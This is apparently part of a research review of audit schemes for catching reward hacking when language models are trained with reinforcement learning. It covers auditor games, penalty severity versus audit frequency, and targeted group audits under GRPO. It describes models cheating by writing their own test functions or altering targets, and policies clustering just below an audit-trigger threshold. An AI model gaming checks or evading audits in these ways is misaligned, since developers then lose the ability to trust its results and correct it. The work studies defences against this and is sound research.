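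### Why a harsher penalty can weaken the auditor

So far the audit rate has been fixed. If the auditor is also a model in training, how often it checks depends on its own rewards. In Agarwal and colleagues' basic game, the auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching an error, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ when it audits a correct answer, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. The solver, which writes the answers, is correct with probability $c$. The two are in balance when

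$$c^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching an error, loses 0.5 for auditing a correct answer and loses 0.1 for every check. The solver is then correct 60% of the time. With a gain of 1 and a gap of 20, the auditor checks 5% of answers. Doubling the gap to 40 halves the audit rate to 2.5%, but the solver is still correct 60% of the time.

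A harsher penalty makes the solver more careful at first, so more audits find nothing and reduce the auditor's reward. The auditor then checks less often, until the solver benefits from errors again. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In this model, changing the auditor's rewards works better than raising the penalty. If the auditor receives a reward of 2 for catching an error, the solver is correct 76% of the time.

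People's behaviour only partly matches the theory. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when punishments were higher, as predicted, but offenders responded to punishment more than predicted. The balance is also unstable, so two models in training may circle around it without settling. A developer who fixes the audit rate by rule avoids the paradox, but human reviewers who hardly ever find an error may still check less carefully. The developer can mix known errors into their work so that they have more to find.

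### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as solver and one as auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently worked well. It measured success with a table that gave correct programs the highest score and uncaught errors the lowest.

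The researchers call wrong programs hallucinations and measured them as a share of all samples, including those where the solver declined. On 200 tasks kept out of training, the share fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% with the default rewards fixed throughout, at 60.8% with simple rewards of 0 or 1, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. The reported 52% reduction compares 28.6% with 59.8%. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, the share was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% for the simple rewards.

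Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with simple rewards. It tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. When the researchers forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% across all tasks.

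Whether the solver does better by guessing or declining depends on how often the auditor catches errors. Under the default rewards, a correct program earned 1, a caught error lost 1, and an uncaught error or declining earned 0.1. With an auditor that never flags anything, guessing is never worse than declining. If the auditor caught 30% of errors, declining would be better whenever the solver's chance of being right was below 27%.

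In the run with these rewards, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of programs partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox. But more than half of the solver's samples were still wrong programs, so there were plenty of errors to find. The auditor may have stopped testing almost all programs mainly because it lost 2 points for an invalid test and earned only 1 for catching an error.

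Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment also used known tests throughout to determine which programs were correct, so it shows how incentives can shape behaviour when the truth is available, but not that an auditor can replace that information.

For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random choice comes after the answer and the flag are final, so an auditor can't hide errors by not flagging them. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the auditor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If the judge also reviews a random 5% of the unflagged answers, it sees 62% of the wrong answers and 14.5% of the correct ones, or about 19% of all answers. If the judge catches 70% of the errors it reviews and rejects 5% of the correct answers, a gap of 2.3 is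 enough to discourage an error that gains 1. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would require a gap of 8. The researchers have not yet tested this scheme, and it can backfire if the auditor flags correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones

If only the product of probability and penalty matters, the policy that takes the least work is to audit very rarely and punish very harshly. Becker drew this conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Evidence about people gives it limited support. According to the survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, most studies find that the probability of punishment deters crime, and that severity deters it less.

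Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the same question in RLHF. They trained a small Qwen3 model against a small reward model and treated the average score of two much larger reward models as the truth. An audit replaced the small reward model's score with this average. If the small reward model had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted a fine that grew with the size of the overrating. The researchers kept the product of the audit rate and the fine's rate at 1, so Becker's reasoning predicts equal results for every combination of the two. Two other language models compared the trained policy's answers with those from before reinforcement learning.

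| Outputs audited | Fine per point of excess | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Rare audits with heavy fines barely improved on no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. With 2% of outputs audited, a few heavily fined outputs dominated each update, and the strongest push against a single output was almost four times as large as with 20% audited. The more accurate scores that extra audits bring into training explain little of the difference, since auditing 5% of outputs without fines reached only 68.0%.

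The researchers also tried auditing the outputs on which two small reward models disagreed most. This raised the preference rate to 73.1%. But as the policy changed, the models disagreed more often, and the share of audited outputs grew from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Per audit, targeted selection was no more effective than random selection.

If a fixed rule decides which outputs are audited, the policy can also learn to avoid triggering it. About 3.7% more outputs than expected fell just below the disagreement threshold that triggered an audit, while there was almost no such excess under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, and the policy clearly didn't avoid audits on a large scale.

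### How rollouts compete within a group

Targeting made a much larger difference in experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the policy answers each prompt several times and training compares the answers with one another. An answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

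where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In one of their environments, a program that passed the weak check earned 3.5 and a well-formed program that failed it earned 0.5. If one of 16 rollouts passes, the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the lone pass has an advantage of $(3.5 - 0.69)/0.75 = 3.75$. If twelve pass, the average is 2.75 and the standard deviation 1.34, so each pass has an advantage of only 0.56. In general, when $k$ of $K$ rollouts pass and the others all earn the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

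$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The weak check can't distinguish a correct answer from an accepted error, so the formula applies to both. An uncaught error therefore gains most when few other answers to the same prompt pass. Auditing a lone passing answer can remove an advantage of 3.75, while auditing all twelve passing answers in the other group can remove a combined 6.7, or 0.56 per audit.

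### Why a caught error has to score below a failure

The obvious correction is to give a caught error the same reward as any other failed answer. If the only passing answer in a group of 16 is a caught error, all 16 rewards become 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The audit removes the reward for this error but doesn't discourage it, while unaudited errors on other prompts still earn their full reward.

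Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty, which sets the reward for a caught error as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. If the reward is $a$ for a pass and $b$ for a failure, it is $2b - a$ for a caught error, or −2.5 here. The table shows the effect on a group with one accepted error and 15 failures.

| Reward for the error | Advantage of the error | Advantage of each failure |
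|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +3.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −3.75 | +0.25 |
| −1,000 | −3.75 | +0.25 |

The last row shows the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. A huge penalty increases the spread of rewards in the group as much as it increases the error's distance from the average, so the advantage stays the same. No advantage in a group of $K$ rollouts can fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is −3.75 for 16 rollouts and −2.47 for eight.

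For a lone error, the cap breaks Becker's trade-off between probability and severity. If an auditor checks the group with probability $p$, the error's average advantage under the reflected penalty is

$$(1-p) \times 3.75 - p \times 3.75 = 3.75\,(1-2p)$$

This is negative only if $p$ exceeds 50%. With 5% audits, training still reinforces the error by 3.38 on average, however severe the penalty.

The same factor of $1-2p$ applies to any group whose passes are all errors, if the auditor checks either all of them or none. When the auditor catches only one of several errors in a group, a heavy penalty can also shrink the advantage of the uncaught errors. In runs that checked 40% of passing answers individually, with a penalty of −11.5, accepted errors nearly disappeared in one case but were at 13.7% near the end of the other.

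### Spending the audits where errors gain most

Li and colleagues' method sorts the groups in each batch by how many answers pass. It audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a fixed share of all passing answers. If auditing the next group would exceed that share, the method audits it with a probability that keeps the average share audited on target.

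An invented batch shows why the order matters. Four groups have one passing answer each, a fifth group has 14, and all 18 passes are errors. Without audits, the advantages of these errors add up to 20.1.

| Audits | Sum of the errors' advantages, on average |
|---|---|
| None | +20.1 |
| A third of passes, groups in random order | +2.2 |
| A tenth of passes, smallest groups first | +6.6 |
| A fifth of passes, smallest groups first | −6.9 |
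| A third of passes, smallest groups first | −11.3 |

Training reinforces errors when the sum is positive and discourages them when it is negative. The point where it switches from one to the other depends on the batch. Targeting audits helps less when most errors are in groups where many answers pass.

Li and colleagues prove that their order minimises this sum among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes and apply one fixed penalty. The proof requires that an audit's value never rise with the number of passes. In 144 checks on real batches, the order was optimal in 123 and very close to optimal in the rest.

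### What happened in training

The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems from LeetCode. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran in place of the real tests. A stronger check ran the real tests on the answers chosen for audit. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already cheated successfully in about a quarter of its rollouts. The table gives the share of accepted errors in the last ten steps.

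| Audits | Share of passes audited | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.4% |
| Single answers at random | 33% | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| Whole groups at random | 33% | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 33% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 20% | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 10% | 40.2% and 45.0% |

All the audited runs used the reflected penalty. The researchers repeated each 33% condition three times and the lower-budget conditions twice, with consistent results. Targeted audits ended the cheating within about ten steps. In the first five steps, they found an error 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 46% for audits of random groups, so part of their advantage came from finding more errors.

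The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step but gave caught errors only the failure reward, accepted errors ended at 46.4%. With the reflected penalty, the same selection rule reduced them to 0.04%. Auditing every passing answer with the failure reward alone still left between 1.4% and 21.1% in three runs.

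Correct answers helped the cheating persist. A program that passed the real tests counted as correct even if it also contained its own test function, so training could reinforce the habit of writing one. Late in training, 84% to 95% of all answers contained such a function under random group audits, compared with fewer than 0.5% under targeted audits.

Each run had 10,240 rollouts, as did the small training run whose audits cost $20 each. Targeted auditing at the 33% budget used about 1,350 audits, covering 13% of all rollouts, and would cost $27,000 at that price. Random group auditing used about 2,600 audits because the budget is a share of passing answers, and wrong answers kept passing.

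Ending the cheating didn't make the model better at LeetCode problems. The share of correct answers was about the same with targeted and random group audits, both in training and on new problems. In a second environment, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could cheat by changing the target. There, the model trained with targeted audits was 5.3 percentage points more accurate on new problems than one trained with random group audits, though this result comes from a single comparison.

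### What worked with a 10% budget

A 10% budget left too many rewarded errors unaudited. Li and colleagues raised the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5. Accepted errors fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but were back at 10.2% in the last five steps, and reached 44.9% within ten more steps when training continued.

Multiplying the advantages after the division by the standard deviation avoids the cap. The researchers used a group-level correction proposed by Sakib and colleagues in 2026. It audits each group with probability $q$, calculates how the audit changes the group's advantages, and multiplies the change by $1/q$. For a lone error, the audit changes the advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, a change of −7.5. With $q$ at 10%, the correction multiplies this by ten, giving an advantage of −71.25. On average the error's advantage is

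$$0.9 \times 3.75 + 0.1 \times (-71.25) = -3.75$$

which is exactly what auditing every group would give. In the one LeetCode run with this correction and a 10% budget, accepted errors ended at 0.8%. Another run kept the targeted choice of groups and multiplied the changes by 3.1. It ended at 0.04% with about 460 audits, or 4.5% of all rollouts.

These thresholds don't always hold. When a later test started from step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80, targeted audits with a 20% budget left accepted errors at 31.3%. Cheating had probably spread to groups where many answers pass, which the method audits last. If all 16 answers to a prompt pass, their rewards are equal, so the weak check no longer reinforces the error. But the method would hardly ever audit that group, so the error could persist.

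Li and colleagues could often predict which budgets would work. Before training, they calculated the sum of the errors' advantages on about 1,000 prompts and predicted that the cheating would end if the sum was negative. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. A developer would have to audit the answers to those prompts to make the same calculation. The size of the sum was less informative than its sign. An alternative audit rule made the sum more negative but gave worse results in training.

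### The price of noisy corrections

A random correction can give the same average update as a full audit but may train a worse model. Li and colleagues compared several methods on Countdown-Code, each with three runs and a budget of 28% of passing answers.

One alternative checked single answers at random and enlarged the penalty for each caught error to make up for the unchecked ones. A caught error received a reward of −5.94, while the intended average was −0.8. This method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that would cap the enlarged penalty and distort the average. It reduced accepted errors to below 1%, but its models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits. Some of its answers were cut off by the length limit, but its models were less accurate even among finished answers. The group-level correction ended 8.0 to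 11.5 points behind targeted audits.

Auditing every passing answer gave results within about two points of targeted audits, which used 28% as many checks, so the alternatives' average update was not the problem. Changing the group-level correction to audit groups with few passes more often raised accuracy by 6.8 points in one run. This suggests that the noise and the way the audits were spread caused most of the loss. The improved version chose its audit rates using 5,250 checked answers that didn't count towards its budget.

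An adapted version of the projected correction by Moya and colleagues did much worse here, with accepted errors at 64.8%, although adapting it to this training setup removed its mathematical guarantees. A rule given every true label matched the results of targeted audits with 648 checks instead of 1,403, so better predictions of which passing answers are wrong could save many more audits.

Wang and colleagues' finding that random and targeted audits were equally efficient is compatible with these results. They targeted disagreements between reward models, and they didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Up to half of the unearned reward in their experiments was linked to answer length and surface features such as formatting, which can change gradually. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an answer either cheated or didn't. A good rule for choosing audits depends on how the training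 method rewards errors.

### When the auditor is a person

Li and colleagues' stronger check was a program they assumed to be reliable, and it took so few resources that they could have run it on every passing answer. They didn't test a resource-intensive or imperfect check. Their models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and 40 steps are too few to show whether cheating would return later. Audit theory doesn't yet settle how to use imperfect checks, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

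If a reviewer checks every lone error but catches only a share $s$ of them, the formula for a lone error gives an average advantage of $3.75\,(1-2s)$. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors makes it −1.5. At 52%, the rate of the programmers who reviewed Wen and colleagues' trained model, it is −0.15, so the audit barely discourages the error. At 30% it is +1.5, so training reinforces the error despite the checks. A heavier penalty doesn't help because of the cap.

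When a reviewer catches one error but misses another, the audit can also reinforce the missed one. Suppose two of 16 answers pass, both are wrong, and a reviewer catches one. Both had an advantage of 2.56 before the audit. The caught error's advantage falls to −2.74, while the missed error's rises to 2.74. If reviewers regularly catch one kind of error and miss another, the audits push the policy towards the missed kind.

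False alarms do the most damage where targeted audits concentrate. When only one of 16 answers passes, the problem is probably hard, and a correct answer is rare and valuable. A reviewer who wrongly rejects that answer changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. If this happens to 10% of such correct answers, their average advantage falls to +3.0.

As with Moya and colleagues' method, strengthening the correction could make up for errors that reviewers miss at random, but not for errors they never recognise. The group-level correction would multiply its changes by a further $1/s$, which would add noise and magnify false alarms.

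Human audits would also slow training. Li and colleagues' runs took about two hours, or three minutes per step, and the 33% budget needed an average of 34 audits per step. If each audit took 10 minutes, one person would need more than five and a half hours to audit a single step.

A developer who targets audits still needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the policy is wrong, because targeted audits focus on where errors gain most. In Li and colleagues' first five training steps, the share of errors found was 10 to 17 percentage points higher in targeted groups than in random ones. Later in training, the targeted share could be far too low if the remaining errors are on prompts where almost every answer passes.
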